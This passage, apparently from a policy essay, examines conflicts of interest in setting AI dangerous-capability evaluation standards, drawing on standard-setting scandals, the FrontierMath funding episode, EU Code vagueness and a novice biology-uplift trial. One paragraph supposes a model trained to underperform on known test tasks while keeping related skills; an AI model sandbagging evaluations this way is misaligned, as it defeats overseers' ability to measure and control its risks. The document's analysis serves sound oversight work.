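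If the threshold is too lenient, most of the harm falls on people who neither bought the model nor had a say. An attack would hurt the developer too, through lawsuits and lost customers, but a company can't lose more than it is worth. If an attack caused $500 billion of damage and courts took everything from a developer worth $100 billion, other people would still bear four-fifths of the loss.

Together these steps support the old legal principle that nobody should judge their own case. The principle matters most when the judge's mistakes are hard to see and other people suffer the consequences.

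The claim that developers want a lenient test is the easiest step in this argument to dispute, because they don't always want one. A large developer may welcome an expensive test that small rivals can't afford, and a developer that has already built strong safeguards gains if the standard makes them compulsory. But this changes only the direction of the bias, because a committee would still be letting a company set a rule based on how it affects the company's sales.

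The argument only counts against letting developers make decisions about the standard, so they could still comment on it. It applies much more to the threshold, the comparison group and the scoring rule than to the layout of the reporting form, where a developer's vote would do little harm.

### The case for letting them in

Developers hold the models and the records of earlier tests, so they know which settings raise a model's score and how long a proposed test would take. A committee that doesn't consult them might require access to a model version that doesn't exist, or specify an elicitation method that developers no longer use.

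Developers also have to comply with the standard, and those that helped to write it are more likely to do so willingly and have less reason to fight it in court. This matters most when the standard is voluntary, since a developer can ignore it if it seems unworkable. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Standards and anti-competitive behavior* (2011) defends participation by interested parties in standard-setting generally as ethical and valuable if the committee is balanced and its members disclose their interests.

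These are good reasons to include developers, but not all of them justify giving developers a vote. Developers can share their knowledge as witnesses without one. The need for their willing compliance is a better argument for a vote, but that argument weakens once a legislature makes the standard compulsory.

### What firms did with a say in product standards

The ASME boiler code that contains the pressure test also gave one company a way to damage a competitor. As the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), McDonnell & Miller had for decades dominated the market for devices that shut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. In early 1971 it lost an important customer to a newcomer, Hydrolevel, whose device included a time delay. According to ASCE, the delay prevented unnecessary shut-offs when the water surged or bubbled.

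John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, drafted a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code. They worded it to get a negative answer. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, who could reply without consulting the subcommittee if he treated the reply as "unofficial". His reply, on ASME stationery, in effect declared Hydrolevel's product unsafe, although a device with a delay would still have cut off the fuel in time if mounted high enough. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then told customers that the rival product failed the code.

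Hydrolevel complained, and the committee conceded in its reply that the code did not prohibit time delays. But James, who by then chaired the subcommittee, suggested adding a warning paragraph to the reply, and customers stayed wary. When ASME later investigated, it did not discover James's part in the original letter and concluded that its officials had acted properly. Hydrolevel sold its remaining assets for salvage before the case came to trial.

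The Court held ASME liable because ASME's reputation had given the letter its force. Three dissenting justices objected that such damages could cripple a nonprofit whose volunteers answered 20,000 to 30,000 enquiries a year about the boiler code alone. Nobody had to change the code itself, so anyone who limits developers' votes on an AI standard also needs to decide who will interpret it afterwards, for instance when an evaluator asks whether a chatbot belongs in the comparison group.

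In the second case, *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the firms used votes. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many American states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 one of its expert panels approved a proposal to allow plastic conduit, the tubing for electrical wires, alongside steel. The proposal needed a simple majority at the annual meeting. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it, including sales agents and the wife of a sales director, and spent over $100,000 on fees and expenses. Group leaders directed the voting with walkie-talkies and hand signals, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted, the proposal would have passed without them by 390 to 164.

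The association's board rejected an appeal because the steel companies had circumvented its rules without breaking them. The Court did not accept this defence, reasoning that private standard-setting can benefit competition only if safeguards prevent members with economic interests from biasing the process. The jury had found that the largest steel company acted at least partly because it genuinely believed plastic conduit was unsafe, and there was some scientific reason to worry about toxic fumes in high-rise fires. A standards committee therefore can't protect itself from bias by admitting only sincere people.

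In both cases a company used a standard to keep out a competitor, and the competitor had the money and the motive to sue. No competitor would have a similar reason to sue over a lenient threshold for AI models. The people at risk would not know that they were, so competition law would offer them little protection.

The fire at Grenfell Tower, which killed 72 people in a London block of flats in June 2017, is a closer parallel. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found "systematic dishonesty" among the firms that made and sold the cladding panels and insulation. Celotex made most of the insulation, and its wall system failed a large fire test in early 2014. The company added fire-resistant boards at critical points for a second test that May, which the system passed, but did not mention the boards in its marketing. Another insulation maker, Kingspan, used a 2005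 test of one wall to sell its product for tall buildings in general. Arconic, which made the panels, concealed from the market how dangerous they were when folded into the box shape used on the tower.

The inquiry found that the Building Research Establishment, the formerly state-owned laboratory that ran Celotex's tests, was complicit in the May test. It also found that the laboratory had in some cases put accommodating existing customers ahead of rigour. These findings concern tests and certificates rather than committee votes, but they bear on what a standard should leave to the company being tested. A developer might similarly test its model with one set of safeguards and sell it with another, or report only the last of several attempts. An evaluation standard should therefore fix the configuration and require developers to report every attempt.

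### Influence without misconduct

Scandals are a biased sample, because nobody writes a judgment about a committee on which interested firms behaved well. Medicine offers broader evidence. In 2017 Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical research, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by Andreas Lundh and colleagues. The review covered 75 papers that compared studies of drugs and medical devices by who paid for them.

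Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The few papers on side effects were too imprecise to show whether sponsorship affected those results.

Sponsored studies scored no worse on the usual quality checks, and they were somewhat better at keeping participants and researchers from knowing who received which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the standard checks could not explain the difference in results. This supports the claim that outsiders can't easily detect leniency, since even trained reviewers with a checklist could not find the source of the difference.

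Companies may get favourable results partly because they pay mainly for trials of products that are likely to succeed, but that can't be the full explanation. In 2006 Stephan Heres and colleagues examined 33 company-funded trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs directly with one another. In 90% of them, the overall result favoured the sponsor's drug. Depending on who paid, one drug did better than a second, the second did better than a third, and the third did better than the first. A sponsor can influence such a result by choosing the rival drug's dose or the scale for measuring improvement, much as a developer can by choosing the comparison group for an uplift trial.

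Commercial pressure may distort dangerous-capability tests more than drug trials. A drug company usually has to run a competent trial to find the effect it wants. An AI developer wants to find no uplift, and a small or low-effort trial can easily miss uplift that exists.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The AI developer OpenAI has paid for a test of its own models. The test, FrontierMath, is a set of very hard mathematics problems produced by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI. FrontierMath does not measure a dangerous capability, but a developer could pay for a biology test in the same way. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and owns them. Epoch can test any company's models on them, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share them with anyone else.

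Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 without naming OpenAI. Its contract barred it from naming OpenAI without permission, which OpenAI gave only shortly before it presented its o3 model in December. Fortune (2025) reported that o3 scored a little over 25% on the benchmark, while earlier models had scored less than 2%. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was paying. Epoch admits that the contract would have allowed it to tell them that the sponsor was an AI company, so OpenAI's terms explain only part of the secrecy.

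OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch said in a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that the two organisations had a verbal agreement not to use this material for training. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but The Decoder quotes him as writing that Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on a held-out set it was still developing.

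An Epoch director had called the held-out set "unseen" by OpenAI, but Epoch then clarified that OpenAI would receive the statements of its 50 problems, though not the solutions. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, criticised this and called the messaging muddled. His criticism was reasonable, because a company with the statements could pay mathematicians to solve them or train its model on similar problems.

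No public evidence shows that OpenAI did either. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%, compared with the 25% reported in December 2024. The gap doesn't prove misconduct, because OpenAI may have used more computing power in December, the released model was a different version, and Epoch had changed the set of problems. But in December 2024 nobody outside the two organisations could have checked the 25% figure, and few people knew there was a reason to check it.

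Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. It has largely kept this promise. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the page for the hardest problems, now states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch obtained a grant from the foundation Schmidt Sciences for a newer test made up of unsolved problems. It charges for the programs that check answers, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* commits to giving all buyers access on the same terms, and never exclusively.

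Epoch AI's *Funders* lists work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and discloses that Epoch invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor stocks. One of the OpenAI entries is a 2026 "FrontierMath Data Audit", and Epoch corrected errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems that year. If the audit found those errors, OpenAI's money improved the test. Disclosure lets readers take all these ties into account, but it doesn't remove the advantage OpenAI still has from its exclusive access.

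### Five possible roles

An interested party could have several roles between a complete ban and ordinary membership. Cancer research, clinical medicine and auditing have each tried some of them.

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, convenes scientists to judge whether substances such as pesticides cause cancer. These judgments, published in its *Monographs*, can cost an industry a lot of money. IARC (2019) asks every participant to declare employment, consulting, research support and other financial interests, and sends official invitations only after assessing the answers. Scientists without a significant conflict of interest form the working group, which writes the text and makes the evaluation.

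IARC lets people who have valuable knowledge but also a conflict of interest attend its meetings as "Invited Specialists". They can't chair a meeting, draft text that describes or interprets cancer data, or take part in the evaluation. Companies can send "Observers" with relevant scientific credentials. The chair may let Observers speak, generally after listening to a discussion, but they can't draft anything. They also agree not to lobby participants. IARC records that at one meeting they agreed not to offer participants meals or other favours. IARC asked the working group's members to report any attempt to influence them.

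These roles apply to people with interests on any side. When IARC assessed the weedkiller glyphosate in 2015, an Observer attended for Monsanto, which sold it, and an Invited Specialist received a part-time salary from the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group. IARC relies on publicly available evidence, so it can evaluate a chemical without the manufacturer's help. A committee on AI testing would need unpublished results from developers. It would also have to oblige them to answer its questions, because a witness who chooses what to reveal can mislead a committee even without a vote.

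Clinical guidelines, which recommend treatments to doctors, pose a harder problem because many of the leading specialists earn money from the treatments in question. In 2009 the National Academies warned that many organisations producing guidelines had no clear policy on conflicts of interest and did not disclose who funded them. Two years later the Institute of Medicine, then part of the Academies, issued rules saying that members of a guideline panel should declare their interests before appointment, sell investments that the guideline could affect, and stop doing marketing work for companies or sitting on their advisory boards. Whenever possible, nobody on the panel should have a conflict. If a panel needs people with conflicts, they should be a minority and should not chair it. Funders should have no role in developing the guideline.

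The words "whenever possible" give the organisation that picks the panel a lot of discretion. The rules were also voluntary. American Medical News (2012) reported that fewer than half of guidelines met most of the institute's standards, which covered much more than conflicts of interest.

Until 2002, a board of American auditors' own professional association wrote the standards for auditing public companies. After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which gave this power to a new Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board has five full-time members, and exactly two of them must be or have been certified accountants. Members can't share in an accounting firm's profits. Fees from public companies, not audit firms, originally funded the board. The Securities and Exchange Commission must approve the board's standards, and audit firms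 can still comment on drafts.

The profession kept some influence after the change. In 2003 the PCAOB adopted the profession's existing standards as an interim measure, and some of them stayed in force for more than twenty years. A rule about voting also could not stop other kinds of influence. In 2019 the audit firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, partly because its staff had used confidential lists leaked from the PCAOB that showed which audits the board planned to inspect. Some of the people involved had moved from the PCAOB to KPMG. Still, the case is useful for AI because it shows that a government can take standard-setting away from the experts who have to comply while continuing to hear from them.

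| Role | What a developer could do | Precedent | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exclusion | Nothing beyond what it publishes | Funders under the 2011 guideline rules | The committee lacks knowledge that only developers have |
| Evidence without drafting | Answer questions and comment on drafts | Audit firms since 2002; IARC's Observers, within limits | It may reveal only what suits it |
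| Drafting without a vote | Write assigned technical passages | IARC's Invited Specialists | Wording can settle a dispute before the vote |
| Capped minority | Draft and vote | Guideline panels; ANSI's balance rule | The minority may hold a veto |
| Disclosure only | Anything, once it has declared its interest | FrontierMath since 2025 | Readers learn of the bias but can't remove it |

A standard-setting body can give developers different roles in different parts of the standard. Developers could draft the passage on how testers connect securely to a model, because they know their own systems and a mistake there would soon become obvious. They should give evidence on the threshold, the comparison group, elicitation and the scoring rule, but leave the drafting of those parts to others. That evidence should be public wherever security allows, so that a rival or a former employee can contradict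 it.

Developers may say they won't follow a voluntary standard unless they have a vote on it, and some might refuse. But if the standards body gave them control over the threshold in return for their cooperation, the standard would be widely adopted, with little reason for the public to trust it. The body could instead publish each developer's objections alongside the standard and let governments, customers and insurers judge any refusal to follow it.

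### How a minority gets a veto

The effect of a cap on developers' seats depends on the voting rule. Suppose a committee has 12 members, 4 of them from developers, and needs a three-quarters majority, or 9 votes, to adopt a standard. The other 8 members can't reach 9 even if they all agree, so the developers can block any standard by voting together. ANSI's one-third limit for safety committees would allow exactly this number of developers.

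If a committee has *n* members and a decision needs approval from a fraction *q* of them, a group can block it by holding more than (1 − *q*)*n* seats. On a 12-member committee with a three-quarters rule, developers would need four seats to block a decision. Under a two-thirds rule, they would need five.

Developers can benefit from a veto without using it. Suppose the 8 other members all want a limit of 15 points on uplift, and the 4 developers would accept nothing stricter than 18, 22, 25 and 30 points respectively. To get the ninth vote it needs, the committee has to raise the limit to 18. If the developers agree to vote as a bloc and hold out for 30, the committee must choose between 30 and no standard. The minutes might then record a unanimous vote for 30, with no sign of a dispute.

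What happens when a committee fails to agree matters as much as the vote count. A developer that can sell its model while there is no standard benefits from delay. If a strict interim limit applies until the committee agrees on something else, developers have a reason to compromise, and the members who favour strictness lose little by waiting.

Now suppose the developers give evidence but don't vote. A three-quarters majority of the remaining 8 members is 6 votes. The committee can still hear the same evidence, but it no longer needs a developer's consent. Any 3 members can still block the standard, so the choice of members still matters.

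### Others with money at stake

Rival developers can have different interests in a standard. A company that publishes its model's weights can't monitor users or withdraw access, so it would lose more from a standard requiring those controls than a company that sells access over the internet and can do both. A company whose model is weak at biology would lose little from a strict biology test that holds up a competitor. Some disagreement among developers is useful to a committee because each knows enough to expose another's self-serving arguments. But they all want to keep testing costs low, so on that subject four developers may provide no more independent judgment than one.

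Paid evaluators gain from a standard that requires many tests, and AEF-1 asks them to disclose their conflicts of interest. Insurers pay for accidents, so they share the public's interest in preventing them, but only up to the limit of the policy. An insurer that has sold a developer $100 million of cover loses the same amount whether an attack does $1 billion of damage or $100 billion, so it has little financial reason to care about the difference. Insurers might also want a standard that obliges developers to buy insurance. In the boiler case, Hardin was a vice president of an insurance company and still helped a manufacturer against its rival.

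Governments also buy models. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A ministry that depends on a model may not want a test that delays the next version, and a military cyber unit may want the capability that the test treats as dangerous. Governments also hope for tax revenue and an advantage over other countries. Even those interests that are not strictly commercial can bias a committee in the same way, as the NSA's part in Dual_EC_DRBG suggests.

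On the committee of 8, two paid evaluators and an insurer would be enough to block a standard. But excluding everyone with any financial interest might leave too few people who understand the subject. A more practical rule would bar members only from votes that affect their income. An evaluator could vote on the threshold but not on how many outside tests a developer must buy, and an insurer could vote on the scoring rule but not on whether insurance should be compulsory. A defence ministry that buys models could give evidence about attackers, but the government's vote could go to a public health agency, which would have to deal with the victims of a biological attack.

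## Precise requirements, and how to keep them current

Barring developers from voting on a threshold achieves little if the committee sets it at "meaningful uplift" without giving a number. Someone must then decide what counts as meaningful after the results are in. Unless the standard names someone else, that will be the developer, which has a financial interest in selling the model.

### Who decides what a vague word means

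An undefined term weakens a standard's legitimacy because it passes a decision from the people who wrote the standard to whoever applies it. Suppose an independent and balanced committee prohibits the release of models that provide "meaningful" uplift, and has a limit of about 5 percentage points in mind. A trial then measures an uplift of 8 points. The developer thinks anything under 15 is too small to matter and releases the model, and nobody can show that the developer has broken the standard. Critics who would have accepted the committee's limit because it was set fairly have no such reason to accept the developer's.

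Laws often use vague terms such as "reasonable care". Judges decide case by case what these terms mean, publish their reasons and follow earlier rulings. An evaluation standard can likewise leave a term open if it names an independent body to interpret the term and requires that body to explain its decisions. AI testing has no comparable set of rulings yet, so the developer's interpretation usually stands.

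A requirement can be vague in four ways. It may rely on an undefined qualifier, such as "appropriate" or "significant". It may omit the threshold, the method for determining whether a model has reached it, or the consequence of reaching it. The EU's code for AI developers and the developers' own safety policies contain examples of all four.

### "Appropriate" access in the EU Code

Independent experts drafted the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* is a copy of that chapter.

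It requires developers to give evaluators "adequate access" to a model, including a view of its internal workings "as appropriate". A glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. It defines best practice as what the developers of such models accept as the best way to do this. If they all accepted that evaluators need only type questions and read the answers, that would be best practice and could therefore be appropriate. The companies that must follow the rule therefore help to define it. An introductory passage limits their influence by recognising that appropriate measures will "often" have to match the state of the art.

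In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) try to work out what appropriate access would mean in practice, and describe three levels. At the first, evaluators can only question the model and receive minimal information about it. At the second, they also see some of its internal signals and get substantial information, for instance about its safeguards. At the third, they have full access to its internals and can train it further. The paper matches these levels to best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods, so on its reading all three can count as appropriate. It suggests the first level for minor updates and the third for "step-changes" in capability. Matching access to the size of the change is sensible, but someone would have to decide which changes count as step-changes.

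The Code is more specific about time, giving at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An outsider can see that this was short by comparison, but can't conclude that Anthropic broke a rule, because the Code offers the 20 days only as an example.

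### Elicitation without a method

The Code requires at least "state-of-the-art" elicitation techniques and tells developers to match what the relevant attackers could do. But developers write the attack scenarios, so they choose the attackers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares this rule with what developers have reported doing. For some reported results on chemical, biological and similar tests, for example, the model had five attempts. A model that succeeds in 20% of single attempts will succeed at least once in five about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). A developer could describe either figure as the result of state-of-the-art elicitation, but only the second would exceed a 50% threshold.

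The Code's safety chapter describes an attacker much more precisely for model theft than for elicitation. It requires developers to protect their models against, among others, a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million and start without access to the company. A similar definition for elicitation would let outsiders check whether evaluators had tried as hard as such a group could.

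Leaving out numbers was partly deliberate. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained no key performance indicators, said not to expect any in the final text, and strengthened the reporting duties instead. Developers must now describe their tests and elicitation to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these rules, and include at least five random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. That gives a capable regulator a lot of evidence. The public gets only summaries, and only when publishing them is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, so most of the people at risk have to trust the AI Office's interpretation of "appropriate".

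### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

The Code also lets developers set the thresholds. For each of the main risks, they must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and explain how these keep the risk acceptable. Developers publish such levels in safety frameworks, their policies for handling severe risks.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets its "High" level for biology at "meaningful" help to novices in creating a known threat. It measures this help against the tools available in 2021, and this fixed baseline stops small increases from adding up unnoticed. But the framework doesn't specify how much help is meaningful or which trial would show it. The version of Anthropic's policy in force for much of 2025 similarly set a level at the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training to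 obtain and use biological weapons.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria. Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition.

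These grades should be read with some caution. The graders worked at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI companies' risk management, and adapted their criteria from a proposal that one of them had co-written. The proposal borrows from aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods, so any young industry would score badly. The graders also assessed companies' promises rather than their conduct. Their comparison between companies is harder to dismiss, because a company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The vagueness of companies' commitments therefore can't all be due to not knowing how to write better ones.

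Companies revise their frameworks, so the grades apply only to the 2025 versions. A newer version isn't necessarily more precise. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. The Code now requires its signatories to log what they changed and why, which at least makes such weakening easier to notice.

Many frameworks are also vague about consequences. Most use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and don't specify who makes the final decision. Several measure risk relative to competitors. A company could then release a model above its own threshold because a rival had already released something similar, and the rival could do the same with its next model.

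In July 2026 the AI Office discussed such "marginal-risk" clauses with the Code's signatories, in a taskforce that the signatories set up to help them apply the Code consistently and that the AI Office chairs. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the AI Office wanted companies to use the clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, which adds two more undefined qualifiers. The people who answer questions about a text can matter as much as those who wrote it, as with ASME's boiler code.

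Companies also have a legal reason to stay vague. Stelling and colleagues point out that California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. A company that promises a trial with 140 people in each group violates its framework if it recruits 120, but it is hard to prove that a company has broken a promise of "appropriate testing". A common standard would remove the disadvantage of being precise, because every developer would have to meet the same requirement.

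### One requirement, rewritten

"Test for meaningful uplift in biological tasks" has all four defects. In a checkable version, an evaluator whom the developer did not choose would have to run a trial on these terms before the model goes on general sale:

- **Model version:** the version that the developer intends to sell, identified by a digital fingerprint of its weights, but with its filters off and a matching copy without trained refusals. Further training requires a new trial.
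- **Elicitation effort:** the highest reasoning setting, every tool that customers will get, and ten hours of training for each participant in using the model.
- **Comparison group:** people with no more than two weeks of laboratory experience. The evaluator assigns them to the groups at random. Both groups have eight weeks and the internet, and the comparison group has no AI model of any kind.
- **Sample size:** at least 140 people in each group, with anyone who drops out counted as a failure.
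- **Statistical rule:** assessors who don't know who had the model judge whether each person completed a set of harmless laboratory tasks. The model passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates lies below 10 percentage points.
- **Consequence:** if the model doesn't pass, the developer must withhold detailed laboratory help from the public until a second evaluator has spent 200 hours trying to get round the restriction and failed.

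A legitimate body might choose other numbers. The requirement is checkable because an outsider with the trial's records could tell whether the developer had met it. The committee could test this before adoption by giving several outsiders the same records and comparing their verdicts, much as STREAM did with model reports.

The figure of 140 depends on how large a rise the committee wants to detect. Suppose 5% of novices complete the tasks unaided, and the committee wants to detect a model that raises this to 15%. For an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the 5% significance level, each group needs about (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.85)/0.10² = 137 people. A slightly more exact formula gives 141.

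Even a large trial can mislead if the statistical rule is wrong. A developer might want to pass whenever the trial finds no statistically significant rise. But a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point rise misses it about one time in five, and the model would then pass. The rewritten requirement makes the developer show that the uplift is below the limit. With the same 280 people, the two rules give a model these chances of passing:

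| True uplift | Rule: no significant rise | Rule: whole interval below 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 98% | 97% |
| 5 points | 64% | 36% |
| 10 points | 19% | 2.5% |

The stricter rule barely affects a harmless model and needs no extra participants. But it stops many models with a real uplift of 5 points, so a committee that considers 5 points tolerable would have to pay for a larger trial.

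An eight-week trial with 280 people is already too much to run for every minor release. The Code's safety chapter exempts a model from some duties if, among other conditions, the model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks than an earlier model that has been through the full process. A biology standard could use held-out written tests in the same way and require the trial only for models that score higher than any model that has already been through it.

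### What a trial with 153 people found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest real trial. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety filters, while the other 76 could use only the internet. The assessors didn't know which group a sample came from.

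Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. This result is consistent with anything from AI cutting a novice's chances by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling them.

In percentage points, the interval runs from about −10 to +7, so the trial is fairly good evidence that these models did not raise completion by 10 points under these conditions. It would satisfy that part of the rewritten rule with little more than half the participants. The two conclusions are consistent because doubling a 5% success rate adds only 5 points.

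A committee therefore has to choose, before the trial starts, whether to limit the difference between the success rates with and without the model or their ratio. If 1,000 people tried to make a weapon, a rise in success from 1% to 3% would mean 20 more successes, but it would be well within a 10-point limit on the difference. A limit on the ratio would catch this rise, but checking it requires a much larger trial. If 5% of people succeed unaided and the model doesn't change that rate, a trial would need about 620 people in each group to have an 80% chance of showing that the model doesn't double it.

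The trial was also less sensitive than Hong and colleagues had planned. They expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. At the success rate they found, they calculated only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

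AI looked more useful on other measures. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the people with AI succeeded against 55.3% of those without, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. If a standard didn't name the outcome that counts, a developer could accurately quote the overall result and a critic could accurately quote the cell culture figures. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem by registering their main outcome before participants started.

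The trial provides little evidence about a model released in late 2026. Participants gained access to GPT-5 partway through, so the trial didn't test a fixed set of models. They had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse. They also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

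### The case against precision

Precise rules go out of date. The AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which anyone with the training records can check. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wrote it for the 5 to 15 companies with the most advanced models. When the Code came out in July 2025, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. The threshold would still be easy to check, but many of the models above it would not be among the most advanced.

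Precise requirements are also easier to exploit. A developer that knows the test tasks can train its model to do badly on them while leaving related skills intact. Held-out tasks make this harder, but other requirements have to be public. If the standard requires ten hours of training for participants, an evaluator who suspects that twenty hours would change the results doesn't have to find out.

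An exact number can look well founded when nobody knows enough to set it, as the Hong trial shows. In a companion survey, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, about two and five times the real rates, respectively. Cell culture, however, was much easier than expected. A committee that took the best advice available in early 2025 could well have written 75 people per group into a standard, and that number would have been wrong. Hong and colleagues also had to lower their pass mark for producing the virus to a fifth of the original, after the practical work had finished but before they knew who had been in which group.

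These are good reasons to expect mistakes, but vague wording doesn't prevent them. A committee that wrote "an adequate sample" in early 2025 would have known just as little, and evaluators would probably have used about 75 people anyway. With a published number, critics can at least point to the error and ask the committee to correct it.

### Principles first, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Jonas Schuett and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles and moving towards specific rules as knowledge grows. It argues that rules are easier to enforce but can become outdated and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better while the risks are poorly understood, safety practices are new and developers are best placed to improve those practices.

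The recommendation depends on regulators closely overseeing how developers apply the principles, and urgently building the capacity to do so. If a regulator is too stretched to interpret the principles, developers will interpret them themselves. Europe has not clearly built that capacity. When the Code appeared, its safety chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and they complained that nobody in the office was assigned to follow developments at the frontier of AI.

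A standard can also set precise rules for some parts of a requirement sooner than for others. A committee can decide now, without further research, whether the comparison group may use last year's chatbot and what happens to a model that fails. There is still little evidence on how many hours of training participants need, so it makes sense to start with a principle for training and replace it with a number after a few trials.

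### Reasons beside the numbers

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) addresses the worry about false knowledge by proposing that regulation require developers to list and justify each assumption behind an evaluation. For an existing model, the main assumptions are that evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm, that a model which fails the stand-in task would also fail the dangerous one, and that elicitation was adequate. Outside experts would review the justifications, and developers would publish them where that is safe.

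Doing this for the rewritten requirement would reveal assumptions that its numbers don't show. One is that attackers have about as much training as the trial's participants and work alone for about eight weeks. Another is that nobody could make the weapon without the skills that the harmless tasks require. If a model could guide a novice along an easier route, the trial would not detect the danger, however many people took part.

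Barnett and Thiergart would halt development if a developer couldn't justify its assumptions adequately. They also believe many of these assumptions can't currently be justified well, especially for models that act on their own, so their rule could stop most frontier development today. People who consider the risk of catastrophe high may welcome that, but a standard that needs wide acceptance probably can't include it. A milder version would require the same safeguards for an unjustified assumption as for a failed test. "Adequately" is also undefined, though here outside reviewers, rather than the developer, would decide whether a justification is adequate.

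### A stable core and annexes that expire

Parts of a standard can change quickly if they are separate from the rest. The core would contain the threat model, the threshold, the consequences and the rules on who may decide what. Dated annexes would contain the tasks, reasoning settings, hours of training and sample sizes, and each would expire after, say, 12 months. A small technical group could revise an annex in weeks, but only the full committee could change the core.

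This division can be abused, because a technical detail may change whether a model passes. For example, letting the comparison group use last year's chatbot might cut a measured uplift from 12 points to 4. The comparison group and the statistical rule therefore belong in the core. For other changes, the technical group could recalculate earlier trial results under the new annex and refer the change to the full committee if any model's verdict would change.

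### When to reopen the text

The Code's safety chapter already specifies when developers must update their own documents. They must reassess their frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think the frameworks are inadequate. They must update their report on a model if new tools or further training have materially changed what it can do, if a serious incident undermines the case for its safety, or if evaluation methods have materially improved. They must generally send the AI Office an update on their most capable models at least every six months.

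The Code itself changes more slowly. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office will review it at least every two years and may issue guidance on unclear concepts in the meantime. After an update, signatories are invited to sign the new text, and they can leave at any time. A stricter Code could therefore cover fewer companies. Those that leave must prove their compliance in other ways and may face more requests for information. The chairs had asked for a way to make emergency updates, in very rare cases, that take effect immediately. The FAQ mentions a streamlined process but no emergency power.

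Words such as "materially" let the developer judge whether an update is due. An evaluation standard could use triggers that an outsider can check, and reopen an annex whenever one of these events occurs:

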